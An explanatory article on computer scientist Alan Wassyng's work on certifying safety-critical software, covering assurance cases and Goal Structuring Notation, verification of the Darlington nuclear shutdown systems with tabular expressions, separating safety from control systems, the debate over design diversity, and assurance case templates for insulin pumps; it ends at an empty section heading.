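# Alan Wassyng on assurance cases and certifying machine-learning-enabled safety-critical systems

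## Wassyng's career and the problem of certifying software

Alan Wassyng is a professor in the Department of Computing and Software at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario. He studies the software in safety-critical systems, such as nuclear shutdown systems, medical devices and cars, which can injure or kill people if they fail or behave incorrectly. For more than thirty years he has worked on how to build and certify such software. Certification is a judgement by a regulator or other assessor that a system meets the criteria for use. Most of his papers have co-authors, very often his McMaster colleagues Tom Maibaum and Mark Lawford. His papers deal overwhelmingly with conventional software, in which programmers write the rules that the machine follows. He has published little on machine learning, where a system derives some of its behaviour from data.

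### Career

Wassyng trained as an applied mathematician at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. McMaster University lists two bachelor's degrees (1970 and 1971), a master's thesis on the motion of record styli and distortion in hi-fi turntables (1974), and a doctorate on solving large systems of linear equations (1979). In 1986 he founded a consulting company, where one of his first projects was an automatic backup system for personal computers.

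From 1989 to 2002 Wassyng consulted for Ontario Hydro, the provincial electricity utility, and its successor Ontario Power Generation. In its profile *Alan Wassyng* (2022), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) records that he led one of the teams that checked the software of the Darlington station's shutdown systems, and that he later helped redesign it. According to an older McMaster University profile, during the same period he built monitoring and control systems for the Pickering nuclear station and consulted on a shutdown system for the Wolsong reactor in South Korea. By 2001 he was teaching at McMaster.

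### The Consortium and the Centre

Wassyng helped to found two organisations. One, the Software Certification Consortium, is an informal group of researchers, engineers and regulators that first met in Arlington, Virginia, in August 2007. In a 2011 talk, *Potential Collaboration between the Software Certification Consortium and the High Confidence Software*, Wassyng recalled that he and his colleagues had started a similar initiative in 2004 but could not get people to take it seriously. People join the consortium as individuals, and its steering committee at the time of the talk included two staff members of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The consortium nevertheless disclaims any explicit endorsement by regulators or companies in its 2010 charter. It can recommend changes to standards but cannot impose them.

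For an early project of the Software Certification Consortium, the medical device maker Boston Scientific released the specification of a ten-year-old heart pacemaker. The Consortium invited outside teams to build software for it and submit evidence that the software was safe. The Consortium's meetings have continued since, with a gap between 2019 and 2023. The NRC hosted the twenty-fourth in May 2026. The 2026 agenda has many talks on AI, including one on using large language models to develop aircraft software. Wassyng is not listed as a speaker for 2026, and he was not listed in 2025.

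Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford founded the McMaster Centre for Software Certification in 2009, the same year an Ontario research fund backed a $21 million project on certifying safety-critical systems. The centre's mandate is to develop methods and tools for safe, secure and dependable software, pass them on to companies and regulators, and train graduate students. It also sells consulting, training and certification services. Its project partners have included Ontario Power Generation, IBM, General Motors, Toyota's InfoTech Center, Stellantis and Arrayus, which makes a focused-ultrasound machine for surgery without incisions. Wassyng consulted for the NRC in 2009 and 2013–2014, and has collaborated with the FDA.

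He was the Centre's first director, and some old university pages still list him as director, but Richard Paige took the post in 2020. McMaster's *Dr. Mark Lawford* profile now names Lawford as director, and Paige's profile no longer lists the post among his appointments. The Centre's staff page lists Lawford as acting director.

### Why software is hard to certify

The Consortium's founding paper, *A Software Certification Consortium and its Top 9 Hurdles* (Hatcliff, Heimdahl and colleagues, including Wassyng, 2009), defines certification more strictly than everyday usage does. It says the goal of certification is to determine systematically whether an artifact satisfies "accepted, well defined and measurable criteria". The demanding part is measurement, which Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010) illustrated with a baby walker in *On Software Certification*. A US standard prescribes tests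 for walkers, including one that records the force needed to tip a walker stopped against an obstacle. Anyone can run the test and compare the result with the standard. For pacemakers, they complained, regulators used generic standards about how a company develops its software. They wanted product-focused certification, which judges the finished system by defined tests and measurements. They also conceded that a walker can pass every test and still be a bad idea, which is why Canada banned baby walkers altogether.

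Measurement is harder for software than for walkers because software fails in a different way. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, contrasts software with physical parts. Engineers can often calculate the stress on a part and add a margin. An aeroplane wing, for example, must withstand 1.5 times the greatest expected load. For other parts, they know from experience how often each one fails, and they fit spares, such as a second hydraulic system. They pay little attention to design faults in these calculations, since physical designs are relatively simple and well tried. But "software is nothing but design", Rushby wrote in *Scientific Certification*. A program does not wear out. If it fails, somebody made a mistake in specifying or writing it, and a spare computer running the same program on the same inputs will fail too. *Software Safety Arguments* concludes that a failure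 rate for software is therefore hard to prove in numbers.

Testing provides only limited assurance about software. A program that reads two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Most control programs also store earlier readings, which multiplies the number of cases. An engineer testing a steel beam can infer untested cases from tested ones, because a beam that carries ten tonnes will carry nine. That inference isn't safe for a program, which may work for 9,999 and 10,001 but crash at 10,000. According to the Consortium's charter, software is so difficult to analyse because it is complex and behaves discontinuously in this way. Engineers can measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, but Hatcliff and colleagues point out that the existing measures ignore timing and the many orders in which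 simultaneous tasks can interleave, both common sources of faults.

Some faults escape every test against the specification because the specification itself is wrong. *Positioning Verification in the Context of Software/System Certification* (2011), which Wassyng wrote with Bender, Maibaum and colleagues, stresses that a program can satisfy its specification and still be unsafe. The specification may ask for the wrong thing, or may leave out something about the hardware, the operators or the surroundings. An analysis from the National Academies traces software problems in medical devices largely to poor requirements engineering and neglect of human factors. In his 2011 talk, Wassyng warned that breaking a large program into modules tends to move the complexity into the interfaces between them.

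Some of the difficulty is institutional. At the Consortium's second meeting, in December 2007, participants completed the sentence "Software certification is hard because..." and voted on the answers. The top answer was that developers do not know what a regulator expects to receive, and that the consultants they hire to find out often get it wrong. The second was the lack of a clear definition of evidence and of how to evaluate it.

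### Assurance cases and Goal Structuring Notation

An assurance case is one response to both complaints. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a particular use and environment. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces the idea to a series of serious accidents, beginning at Britain's Windscale nuclear site in the late 1950s, after which the British government wrote assurance cases into its safety regulations. Aviation, the military and the nuclear industry used safety cases before anyone applied them to software.

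Under the practice that assurance cases replace, a developer gave the regulator requirements, designs, test reports and analyses, and the regulator had to work out from them why the developer believed the system was safe. An assurance case states that reasoning explicitly, so others can assess it. *Using Assurance Cases to Guide Verification and Validation of Research Software* (2024) describes a third party, such as a certification body, judging whether the reasoning is convincing.

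Rushby has an example small enough to show the parts. In *Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases* (2010) he imagines a village that wants a soccer field and has space only at the edge of a cliff. The cliff is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, and the village can mitigate it with a fence. A safety case for the field might run as follows:

- **Claim:** people can play on the field without falling off the cliff.
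  - **Sub-claim:** the fence closes off the whole of the cliff edge. **Evidence:** a survey of the finished fence.
  - **Sub-claim:** the fence holds when several players run into it together. **Evidence:** the results of a load test.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw such an argument as a diagram. Each claim is a "goal" in a box, with lines leading down to its sub-goals and finally to the evidence, called "solutions". Other symbols show context and assumptions, such as the number and weight of the players. The argument holds only under these conditions, since a fence tested for children may not stop adults. Wassyng considers GSN the most popular notation for assurance cases. He credits it with getting people to ask safety questions they usually overlook, though he has objections to how engineers use it.

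Bender and colleagues sort evidence by its distance from the product. Immediate evidence is the product itself, which for software includes the requirements and design documents as well as the code. Direct evidence, such as test results and proofs, describes the product's properties. Indirect evidence covers the qualifications of the people who made the product, their tools and the process they followed. In the fence example, the load test is direct evidence and the welder's certificate is indirect. They argue that existing standards rely too heavily on indirect evidence, but they would still keep it.

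### Two claims at the heart of a safety argument

GSN gives an argument a shape and leaves open what the argument has to establish. Wassyng gave his answer in March 2019 at a University of York spring school for young researchers interested in the assurance of autonomous robots. He told them that he was no expert in robotics, but believed that his group's methods applied to it. Wassyng (2019), in *Formal Methods for Certification of Control Software*, put two claims at the heart of a safety argument:

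1. The requirements are correct and complete, and include all the safety requirements.
2. The implementation complies with its requirements, within some stated tolerance.

Validation means checking the requirements against what the world needs, and verification means checking the implementation against the requirements. Wassyng thought that researchers had made good progress on verification, but that most validation was "done very poorly" because it is so difficult. He called validation the most important problem to work on.

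One of his examples shows how a requirement can look exact and still be worthless. Suppose a device must send a data packet every 500 milliseconds, give or take 100. An engineer writes that it must send whenever *t* mod (500 ± 100) = 0, where *t* is the time and "mod" gives the remainder after division. The tolerance then grows with every multiple. The first packet can be sent between 400 and 600 milliseconds, the second between 800 and 1,200, the third between 1,200 and 1,800, and the fourth between 1,600 and 2,400. From 800 milliseconds onward there are no gaps between the windows, so a device that sends at any moment complies. Attaching a fixed tolerance to each multiple of 500 would fix that problem but would still be wrong for this device, because it would tie the packets to an external clock, and the designers wanted each interval to start from the previous packet. Verification would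 not have caught these problems, because the code could match the formula perfectly.

Many engineers would build the argument around hazards instead. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the conditions and interactions that could lead to harm. A common view is that a system is safe once its developers have eliminated or mitigated every hazard the analysis finds. *DesCert* (2022), for instance, describes an assurance case as ensuring that the design mitigates all the hazards through which software might cause the system to fail. Wassyng told his audience that checking hazards this way is "not close to being equivalent" to his two claims, for two reasons.

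A system's requirements interact. A car might have one requirement to lock its doors while moving and another to unlock them after a crash. Both are sensible, but they conflict when a car has crashed and is rolling downhill, so somebody has to decide what the doors should do then. A list that pairs each hazard with its own mitigation can miss such a conflict, so Wassyng wants developers to check the safety requirements against each other and against the ordinary functional requirements.

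The other reason, which he said he felt very strongly about, concerns users. If a system does not do what people expect, they find workarounds, and these can undo the safety that the designers built in. The soccer field example applies here too, though the illustration is not Wassyng's. The village has mitigated its hazard with a strong fence that has no gaps, but nobody thought about how to get the ball back. After the third lost ball, the players start climbing over the fence, which puts them at the edge of the cliff. The safety argument therefore depends partly on players being able to recover the ball, a requirement with no obvious bearing on safety.

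A defender of hazard analysis could reply that a good analysis would have listed the climbing players. That seems right, and it narrows the disagreement, because an analyst who looks for every workaround and every conflict between requirements is already examining what the whole system is for, which is close to what Wassyng asks. His slides cite no incident or figures on workarounds, so his point about them rests on his experience, although the National Academies' finding about requirements and human factors in medical devices gives it some support. His own first claim is no easier to establish, since no method can show that a set of requirements is complete. Beside the two claims he added that they may be enough "if we could do everything perfectly", followed by "(Ha!)".

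Since nobody does everything perfectly, Wassyng also wanted developers to plan how they would support the two claims before they started building, and assessors to examine the process and the people as well as the product. He and his colleagues had sounded more absolute in *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases* (2010), where they held that process should be irrelevant when certifying software. In 2019 he told his audience that he had spent years promoting product focus, but "in addition to, not instead of" the rest.

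He also suggested applying hazard analysis to the development process itself, to find single points of failure. If only expert opinion supports the first claim, a blind spot among the experts is enough to let a dangerous error through, and so is a weakness in the tests if only testing supports the second. He proposed adding mathematical analysis or simulation to the experts' review, and mathematical verification to the tests. Both additions need requirements written in mathematical form, which he admitted is a huge task for some systems, unless engineers can split off a small, separate system that only keeps the large one safe.

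## The Darlington nuclear shutdown systems

Darlington is a four-reactor nuclear station east of Toronto. Each reactor has two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a liquid poison into the moderator, the fluid that slows the neutrons (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, *Case study*, 1994). In 1982 Ontario Hydro decided, with the regulator's agreement, to let computers make all the decisions in both systems, which no Canadian nuclear plant had done before.

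A shutdown system reads sensors for neutron levels, pressure, temperature and coolant flow, compares the readings with fixed limits, and shuts down ("trips") the reactor if any reading is out of bounds. It plays no part in running the reactor. A missed trip could be catastrophic, and a needless one is expensive because the utility has to start up coal or gas plants to replace the lost power.

### Verifying finished software

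Ontario Hydro and Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, which made the reactors, wrote the first version of the software in the 1980s. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, recall that the developers tested it rigorously but did not write detailed enough requirements. By the late 1980s the station was ready to start. The Atomic Energy Control Board, then Canada's nuclear regulator, had no experience of judging safety systems that ran on software, so it turned to the computer scientist David Parnas for advice. Parnas proposed the following procedure for each shutdown system, and the work took place in 1989 and 1990:

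1. The developers wrote a mathematically precise description of what the system should do, using the existing documents and the knowledge of reactor experts.
2. A team of analysts went through the finished code and wrote a table for each subprogram, giving its outputs purely in terms of its inputs.
3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and investigated every mathematical difference to see whether it changed the system's behaviour.
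4. The developers took the regulator through the results in a meeting chaired by an independent consultant.

The second step leaves out the code's intermediate values. Suppose a subprogram adds two readings, *a* and *b*, stores the sum, halves it, stores the result, and trips if that result reaches a limit *L*. Its table needs only one condition, (*a* + *b*)/2 ≥ *L*. Analysts can then compare this condition with the required one, however roundabout the code was.

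The regulator licensed the station conditionally in 1990. It was satisfied that the shutdown systems were safe but allowed no changes to them, because checking even a small change might have meant repeating the whole verification. Ontario Hydro had to redesign the software within a few years so that engineers could maintain it. The delay in licensing had already cost the utility a great deal.

People still cite that cost as a reason to dismiss tables. Lawford and Wassyng (2012) reply in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* that no other formal method would have done better on software written without verification in mind, but they offer no comparison to prove it. The redesign, however, let Ontario Hydro use tables from the start.

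### How a tabular expression works

A tabular expression is a table that defines a function by cases. Each row gives a condition and the function's result when that condition is true. No two conditions may be true at once (disjointness), and one must always be true (completeness), so every possible input matches exactly one row.

In this invented example, a sensor signals a trip when pressure reaches 10 units. The middle row stops the signal from flickering when the pressure hovers around the limit.

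| Pressure | Sensor's trip signal |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | On |
| More than 9.5 but less than 10 | No change |
| 9.5 or less | Off |

If an engineer had written "more than 10" in the top row, a pressure of exactly 10 would have no row, and the table would fail the completeness check. If the engineer had written "9.6 or less" in the bottom row, a pressure of 9.55 would fit two rows, and the table would fail the disjointness check. These mistakes are easy to miss in a paragraph of English, but a software tool can find them in a table without any information about reactors.

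Neither check shows that 10 is the right limit, so nuclear engineers have to be able to read the tables. Lawford and Wassyng say that readability for such experts should be the first priority in choosing a formal method. In the real trip tables, some conditions are phrases in ordinary English, each with a mathematical definition elsewhere in the document. *Software tools for safety-critical software development* (Wassyng and Lawford, 2005) reproduces these tables.

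Tables can also repair the faulty timing rule from Wassyng's 2019 talk, *t* mod (500 ± 100) = 0, which lets a device send a packet at any moment from 800 milliseconds onward. The replacement comes from Wassyng, Lawford and Hu, in *Timing Tolerances in Safety-Critical Software*. It keeps track of when the device last sent a packet, and of a waiting period, which can be any length from 400 to 600 milliseconds. The period can change only after a packet goes out. In simplified wording, the table is:

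| Situation | Send a packet? | Time of last packet |
|---|---|---|
| The condition for sending has just become true | Yes | Now |
| It was already true, and the waiting period is over | Yes | Now |
| It was already true, and the waiting period is not over | No | No change |
| The condition is false | No | No change |

Suppose the device sends its first packet at 0 and its second at 580 milliseconds. The third must follow between 980 and 1,180 milliseconds. The old formula would have accepted a packet at 800, only 220 milliseconds after the second, because it ignored that each packet narrows the window for the next. Its windows were right for each packet taken alone, since the third could fall anywhere from 800 to 1,200 milliseconds when the time of the second is unknown.

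To ignore electrical noise, a shutdown system might trip only if a reading stays above its limit for 300 milliseconds, give or take 50. It must not trip before 250 milliseconds and must have tripped by 350. Between those times, both tripping and not tripping are acceptable, so a program could switch back and forth between them and still meet the requirement as literally written. Wassyng and colleagues rule this out by fixing a single duration for each event, between 250 and 350 milliseconds.

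### The redesign

Ontario Hydro spent much of the 1990s developing and then applying a method for building such software. The engineers wrote the requirements and most of the design as tables. They verified the design against the requirements and the code against the design, which replaced the single large comparison of 1990 with two smaller ones. To make the software easier to verify, they also wrote each subprogram to read all its inputs, then calculate, then set its outputs. If a subprogram read a timer halfway through, the value could change during the calculation, and a proof might be impossible.

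Other rules dealt with the regulator's complaint about maintenance. Wassyng and colleagues describe how the developers listed the changes they thought likely and confined each to one module. They also verified the software for a range of values of each constant, so that engineers could later adjust a limit within that range without a new proof. Some modules existed only to keep hardware details out of the rest of the program. Lawford and Wassyng give the example of a temperature of 500.3 kelvin. A sensor turns it into 3.4 volts, and a converter turns the voltage into the number 2,785. A hardware module then turns that number back into 500 kelvin, so the rest of the program doesn't have to deal with voltages. If someone replaces the sensor, only that module should need to change.

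The trip computer of the first shutdown system had 84 inputs and 27 outputs. Its software had 40,000 lines including comments, about 33,000 of them in FORTRAN and the rest in assembler. The engineers used PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs and can find some automatically, to verify roughly 70% of more than 200 blocks in the two systems' designs. They argued the rest by hand, including blocks that depended on timing. They also repeated by hand everything that PVS had proved, because nobody had shown that PVS was free of errors. The PVS proofs still saved work later, since the team could rerun them overnight after any change to the documents. Testing was still necessary because it ran the real system, whereas the proofs covered only a model of it.

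The regulator had agreed to the process in advance. When the work was done, the regulator chose a "slice" of the system and examined it in detail. The developers could not predict the slice, so they had to do all of the work properly. Wassyng and colleagues recommend this as a model for certification, provided the regulator has already examined the people and the process. It takes much less work than checking everything, but the audit would miss an error confined to an unexamined part.

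In *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, Wassyng and Lawford (2003) look back on thirteen years of this work, during which they adapted academic notations until industry would accept them. By 2011 Wassyng and his co-authors judged that the method had proved itself over time. Wassyng was judging work he had taken part in, and the 2011 paper gives no figures for cost or errors found. The regulator's acceptance of the redesigned systems is better evidence that the method worked, but it doesn't show that another method would have done worse.

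### Separating safety from control

Verification on this scale was feasible because the shutdown systems are small. In 2019, Wassyng put each at about 35,000 lines of code and the reactor's control system at about a million. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2012) gives 30,000 to 40,000 lines for the shutdown systems and more than 500,000 for the control system. By either estimate, the control system is at least twelve times the size of a shutdown system.

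A control system also has a harder job than a shutdown system. It constantly adjusts the chain reaction to get as much power as possible within safe limits, whereas most of a shutdown system's calculations just compare a reading with a limit. Once a shutdown starts, the system normally has to complete it, so the programmers don't need to write logic for cancelling it. Wassyng and his co-authors add that the effort needed to analyse a program tends to grow exponentially with its size, so a program ten times as long is far more than ten times as hard to check.

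They think dividing one big program into modules would not have the same effect, because the complexity moves into the interfaces, as Wassyng had warned in 2011. They conjecture that every problem has a certain complexity that no design can remove, which they call "conservation of complexity". A separate safety system has almost no interactions with the rest. The two systems together are as complex as before, but the one that people's lives depend on is much simpler. They argue from experience, since they concede that nobody has a good way to measure complexity and that counting lines of code is a crude substitute.

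Separation is possible when a small set of requirements, with little or no connection to the rest, can keep the whole system safe. A reactor is well suited to this because shutting it down is the right response to many different dangerous readings. Wassyng and colleagues suggest something similar for radiation therapy machines. A doctor would enter the largest dose allowed for a patient, and an independent device would measure the radiation and ensure that the machine did not exceed that dose. Complete separation may be impossible for systems that adapt or reconfigure themselves as they run, and it is difficult in cars, whose safety functions share brakes and processors with other functions. In such cases, engineers can use partial separation, as in operating systems with a small trusted core that has a narrow interface to everything else.

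Manufacturers were already pressing regulators to relax the separation rule to save money. Wassyng and his colleagues objected that every change to a combined system would raise the question of whether it had damaged a safety function. They expected separation to be cheaper over the life of a plant, but gave no figures.

Separation barely helps with the hard problem of deciding what the limits should be. The analyses behind the limits are not simple, and the chapter describes the correctness of the scientific software used for them as an open research topic. Separation therefore does more to support the first of Wassyng's two central safety claims, that the software meets its requirements, than the second, that the requirements are right.

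### Design diversity and the 2022 panel

A separate shutdown system may not protect the reactor if its own software is wrong. Darlington therefore relies on design diversity. Its two shutdown systems perform the same safety function but have different hardware, programming languages, development teams and ways of stopping the reactor, so that one design error does not defeat both. Each system has three identical trip computers, which protect against a breakdown but not against an error in their shared program.

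Design diversity is expensive, and hazard analysis has improved. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's annual conference in March 2022, six specialists, including an airline pilot who investigates accidents, sat on the panel for a session called *Hazard Analysis for Nuclear Automation*. The moderator asked whether basing the safety evaluation of a reactor protection system on the best hazard analysis could be as effective as the current practice of basing it on design diversity. Most of the panel said yes, several with qualifications. Mark Vernacchia of General Motors pointed out that every component added for safety is another component that can fail.

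Wassyng alone said no, because his group had tried to build assurance cases without relying on diversity and had not yet succeeded. He had no objection to modern hazard analysis. At Darlington, diversity began with the top-level requirements. People make mistakes where a system is complex, so the planners put the complexity in different places in the two shutdown systems, making them less likely to contain the same error. He acknowledged that he had plenty of anecdotes but "very little experimental evidence". He could not prove diversity either necessary or unnecessary, and asked whether it would be responsible to leave it out while nobody knew.

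John Thomas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology replied that separate teams make the same mistakes because programmers share an education, assumptions and gaps in experience. Researchers had studied independently written versions of the same software since the 1970s and found that their errors were not independent. Thomas described a nuclear plant that had bought modules from two suppliers, each of which wrote its own requirements. Both modules passed every check, but months later they interacted in a way that neither supplier had thought to test and caused a significant event. Both had worked as their suppliers intended, but the intended behavior was wrong.

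Engineers who did not know about the flaw later found it by examining the same functions with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for component failures and dangerous interactions, including those with human operators. Thomas said that nuclear engineers had tested the method on more than a dozen such cases. Paul Butchart of the reactor company NuScale reported that his team's STPA produced 82 safety constraints that matched none of the company's existing requirements. By the final design, only 15 had no match. These concerned the operators, and the company put them into its operating procedures.

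Thomas's example is awkward for Wassyng because separate requirements, the remedy used at Darlington, had not prevented the error. But the example comes from a collection of events in which the existing safeguards had already failed. Such a collection can show that STPA finds errors that diversity misses, but not how often diversity makes an error harmless, because it would leave out those cases. Later in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission session, Wassyng welcomed the experiments on STPA but said he knew of none showing that it made diversity unnecessary.

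The two men disagreed less than their answers suggested. Thomas had taken the question to be whether hazard analysis offers something that diversity does not, and he never proposed abolishing diversity. Towards the end he described "a sort of consensus" that each contributes something the other cannot, and that reactors need both. He still thought the evidence favoured hazard analysis if engineers had to choose one for a case like the two suppliers'. The audience was also split, with 54% voting yes in the last tally the organisers read out.

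### An assessor's argument for a reactor protection system

Wassyng and three researchers at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology later gave diversity a more definite place in a safety argument, in *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System* (Gao, Karpati and colleagues, 2023). They took the perspective of someone assessing an application, and proposed that the assessor write a second assurance case, separate from the applicant's, to test whatever seems to need the most attention. Their example uses documents that the Korean developers of the APR1400 reactor submitted to the US regulator.

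The main claim in their example is deliberately narrow. It is that if the systems that feed signals directly to the protection system fail in any credible way, the protection system's design will not cause it to miss a trip. An applicant would never choose this as the main claim, because a safe protection system has to do much more. It is useful to an assessor because it draws on separate parts of the applicant's argument. Supporting it takes evidence about both the requirements and the finished system, so it can expose a gap between them.

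Gao and colleagues divide the claim into one about design and one about operation and maintenance, and then develop the design part according to the kind of failure:

- **Single random failures**, such as a stuck valve. Engineers identify them, work out their effects, and address them, largely with spare equipment. At each step the assessor wants evidence that the method was suitable and that the team applied it properly.
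- **Systematic failures with predictable effects**, such as those from fire or an earthquake. Engineers can design directly against them, for instance with fire barriers.
- **Systematic failures with unpredictable effects**, such as those from software bugs. Everyone expects bugs, but nobody can say how a program containing an unknown one will behave. Engineers have to rely on indirect protection, including diversity, cautious design and several layers of defence.
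- **Failures that nobody anticipated**, for which the protection is also indirect.

This division helps with the panel's question. Engineers can use hazard analysis to deal directly with a failure once they know what it would do, and diversity is one of the few protections left when they don't. The authors admit that it may be difficult to decide which failures belong on which side of the division. Engineers can also misjudge a danger they have identified. The designers of the Fukushima plant in Japan knew about tsunamis and built a seawall, but underestimated how high the water could rise.

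The example is only a partial argument, at the level of conceptual design. An expert assessor confirmed that it reflects how assessors think, but this was a personal opinion, not the regulator's position. The authors also found a weakness in how people construct such arguments. A team usually starts with the main claim and breaks it down until it reaches the evidence, although the logic runs from the evidence up to the claim. The team therefore decides what a test report needs to prove before looking at it, and is inclined to conclude that the report proves it.

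## The case against safety cases, and templates for insulin pumps and cars

Wassyng and his colleagues find several faults in safety cases, including the tendency to read evidence as proof of a claim the team has already made. In 2010 they argued that safety cases could even hold back software certification, because every developer was free to invent a different argument. That criticism grew out of an older complaint about how regulators judge software.

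### Judging the product or the process

In the paper that contrasted baby walkers with pacemakers, Wassyng and colleagues likened certifying software by its development process to trying someone for murder on circumstantial evidence alone. A good process makes a safe product more likely but doesn't guarantee one. If 95 of every 100 pumps developed under some process are safe, an assessor who has checked only the process can't tell whether a particular pump is one of the 95.

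Wassyng and his co-authors thought regulators check the process anyway because it is much easier. Engineers have not agreed on which measurements show that software is dependable, and they cannot test it completely, so they collect supporting evidence and hope it amounts to proof. Other industries were also emphasizing process more at the time. Wassyng and his co-authors accepted that a company needs a good process to make good software, but they objected to using the process as the main test of the software.

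Even then, they wanted process to play some part in certification. They suggested that a regulator describe an idealised process with a fixed set of documents, such as requirements, a design and test reports. Every developer would have to deliver these documents, and the certifier would judge them and the software without assessing how well the developer had actually worked. The group said in a 2010 talk that process should be "irrelevant" to certifying software, but this is less extreme than it sounds because the documents counted as part of the product.

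Wassyng's 2019 advice to also examine the actual process and the people was still a real change. He gave it because he wanted safety planned in advance, and a plan largely describes a process.

### The argument against safety cases

A safety case contains claims about the product and evidence for them, which seems to be what Wassyng's group had been asking for. Maibaum, Wassyng and two colleagues acknowledged this in the 2010 talk. They liked safety cases as a way to structure an argument, but thought developers had too much freedom over what went into it.

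Their argument starts from what the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti called normal design, in which engineers build a familiar kind of product by established methods. Because the methods are familiar, regulators can write detailed rules. For example, a Canadian code for concrete buildings requires the concrete in thin shells to have a specified strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days, and gives a method for calculating the bending force on a footing. Anyone can check whether a building complies, and the rules are based on theory that experiments have confirmed.

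Software engineers never developed a comparable culture, and Maibaum and colleagues feared that safety cases would give them another reason not to. If every developer presents a different argument with different evidence, a regulator who has assessed fifty cases may have learned little that helps with the next. Regulators also have no accepted way to decide whether an argument is good enough. Safety cases also deal only with safety, whereas a medical device in the United States must be safe and effective. These aims can conflict. For example, a very low dose limit on an insulin pump makes an overdose less likely but could leave the patient with too little insulin.

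The group proposed keeping the structured argument but having regulators prescribe, for each kind of product, which properties a developer must demonstrate and sometimes which analysis to use. Robin Bloomfield and Peter Bishop of the consultancy Adelard had already argued against such rules, saying that detailed rules can make safety seem like the regulator's responsibility, go out of date and discourage better methods. Maibaum and colleagues replied that engineers update their codes frequently, and that these objections put creativity ahead of safety.

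The concrete code is an awkward model for software, though. Maibaum and colleagues acknowledged that engineers can prescribe because they have evidence, and that most software standards rest on anecdotes. A regulator who prescribed a software analysis in the same detail would usually lack experiments like those behind the rules for concrete. Their proposal therefore depended on research that, by their own account, hardly anyone had done.

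### What the diagrams leave out

By 2019 Wassyng had a more favourable view of safety cases in practice. He thought Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and similar notations had made systems safer, and he had seen engineers and students pick up the basic idea very quickly. But he complained that the structure of a case depends on its author's experience and taste. He also saw some confirmation bias, and thought the diagrams give people false confidence because the reasoning looks more rigorous than it is.

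Wassyng described working out how a change affects safety as "difficult to impossible". For example, if a manufacturer adds a light to an insulin pump's screen, the light uses power, so it affects claims about the battery as well as the display. These claims may be on distant branches of the diagram. He was still working on related problems in 2025, when he, de Moraes Machado, Lawford and colleagues proposed a method for tracing connections between several assurance cases.

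His most basic objection is that the diagrams often contain no argument. They show which sub-claims a claim rests on, but not why the claim follows from them. In *A Template for an Assurance Case*, Wassyng (2015) made fun of a typical explanatory note, "Argue over mitigation of hazards". He said a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers could, in the same style, be "Argue over the product of known primes + 1". That note has the right idea but leaves out the proof. In the full proof, you multiply all the primes on any finite list and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors must be missing from the list, and no finite list can contain every prime.

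The safety case for the clifftop soccer field is similarly incomplete. A fence half a metre high could have no gaps and pass the load test, but a player could easily fall over it. Anyone who tried to write down why the two sub-claims make the field safe would probably notice that neither is about the fence's height.

A defender could object that a safety argument is not a mathematical proof. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), most safety arguments are inductive, meaning the evidence supports the claim without making it certain. In *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), Wassyng, Joannou and colleagues accept that such arguments cannot be proofs in the usual sense, but they still want developers to write down the reasoning at every step. They admit that researchers disagree about what form this reasoning should take.

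### Assurance case templates

In 2010 the group thought templates might help regulators but would probably not be enough. *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?* (Wassyng, Singh and colleagues, 2015) proposed replacing existing process standards with templates. An assurance case template is an argument for a whole class of products. Experts write it before development starts, specifying the claims each product must satisfy and the evidence the developer must supply.

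Infusion pumps, which deliver fluids such as insulin or painkillers into the body, were an obvious place to try this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had begun recommending assurance cases for them because so many pumps were failing, even though international standards already governed how companies made them. But Chen, Lawford and colleagues, including Wassyng (2013), complained that the FDA's guidance did not make clear how to evaluate these assurance cases.

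To see how a template works, imagine writing an assurance case for one insulin pump and then another for a similar pump. Most of the claims would be the same, although the evidence would differ. Some branches would apply to only one of the pumps, so a template marks these as options. Wassyng and his co-authors give an example of each kind:

- **Include the branch if the product has the feature.** Some pumps have a light for reading the screen in the dark.
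- **Choose exactly one branch.** Some pumps attach to their tubing with a standard part called a Luer connector, and others use a different connector. Each has its own advantages and risks.
- **Choose one or more branches.** A pump may receive glucose readings directly from a meter, let the user type them in, or allow both. Typing them in probably creates fewer security problems.

At the end of each branch, the template describes the required evidence and gives acceptance criteria, the conditions the evidence must meet to support the claim. For example, the required evidence might be test results, and the criteria might specify how much of the program the tests must exercise and how many failures can remain.

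A template answers several of the earlier objections. A regulator would see the same basic argument from every manufacturer and could become expert at judging it. Developers would have less room for confirmation bias, because other people would have set the criteria before any results existed. Manufacturers, researchers and regulators would write the template together, and could bring more skill to the reasoning than a single company might have. The template would be public, whereas most industrial assurance cases are secret. Wassyng and his colleagues say they have seen poor cases but cannot cite them, which makes their account of current practice hard to check.

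Templates do less to help with changes. The group tries to keep the top of the argument stable by putting anything specific to a product lower down. In the 2016 chapter, Wassyng and colleagues say the top claims should not have to change from one product to another. But one of the four claims had already changed since the 2015 version, which covered safe behaviour when hardware fails, while the 2016 version covers operation within the stated assumptions. They also admit they have no equivalent of the method Darlington's programmers used to confine each likely change to one module.

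They also acknowledge that developers might fill in a template mindlessly, as they do with checklists, and that any template will have omissions. One mistake in a shared template's reasoning could also affect every manufacturer that uses it, a concern similar to the one behind the case for diversity at Darlington. They answer that a community can correct a mistake once for everybody, although somebody has to notice it first.

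### From a hazard to its evidence

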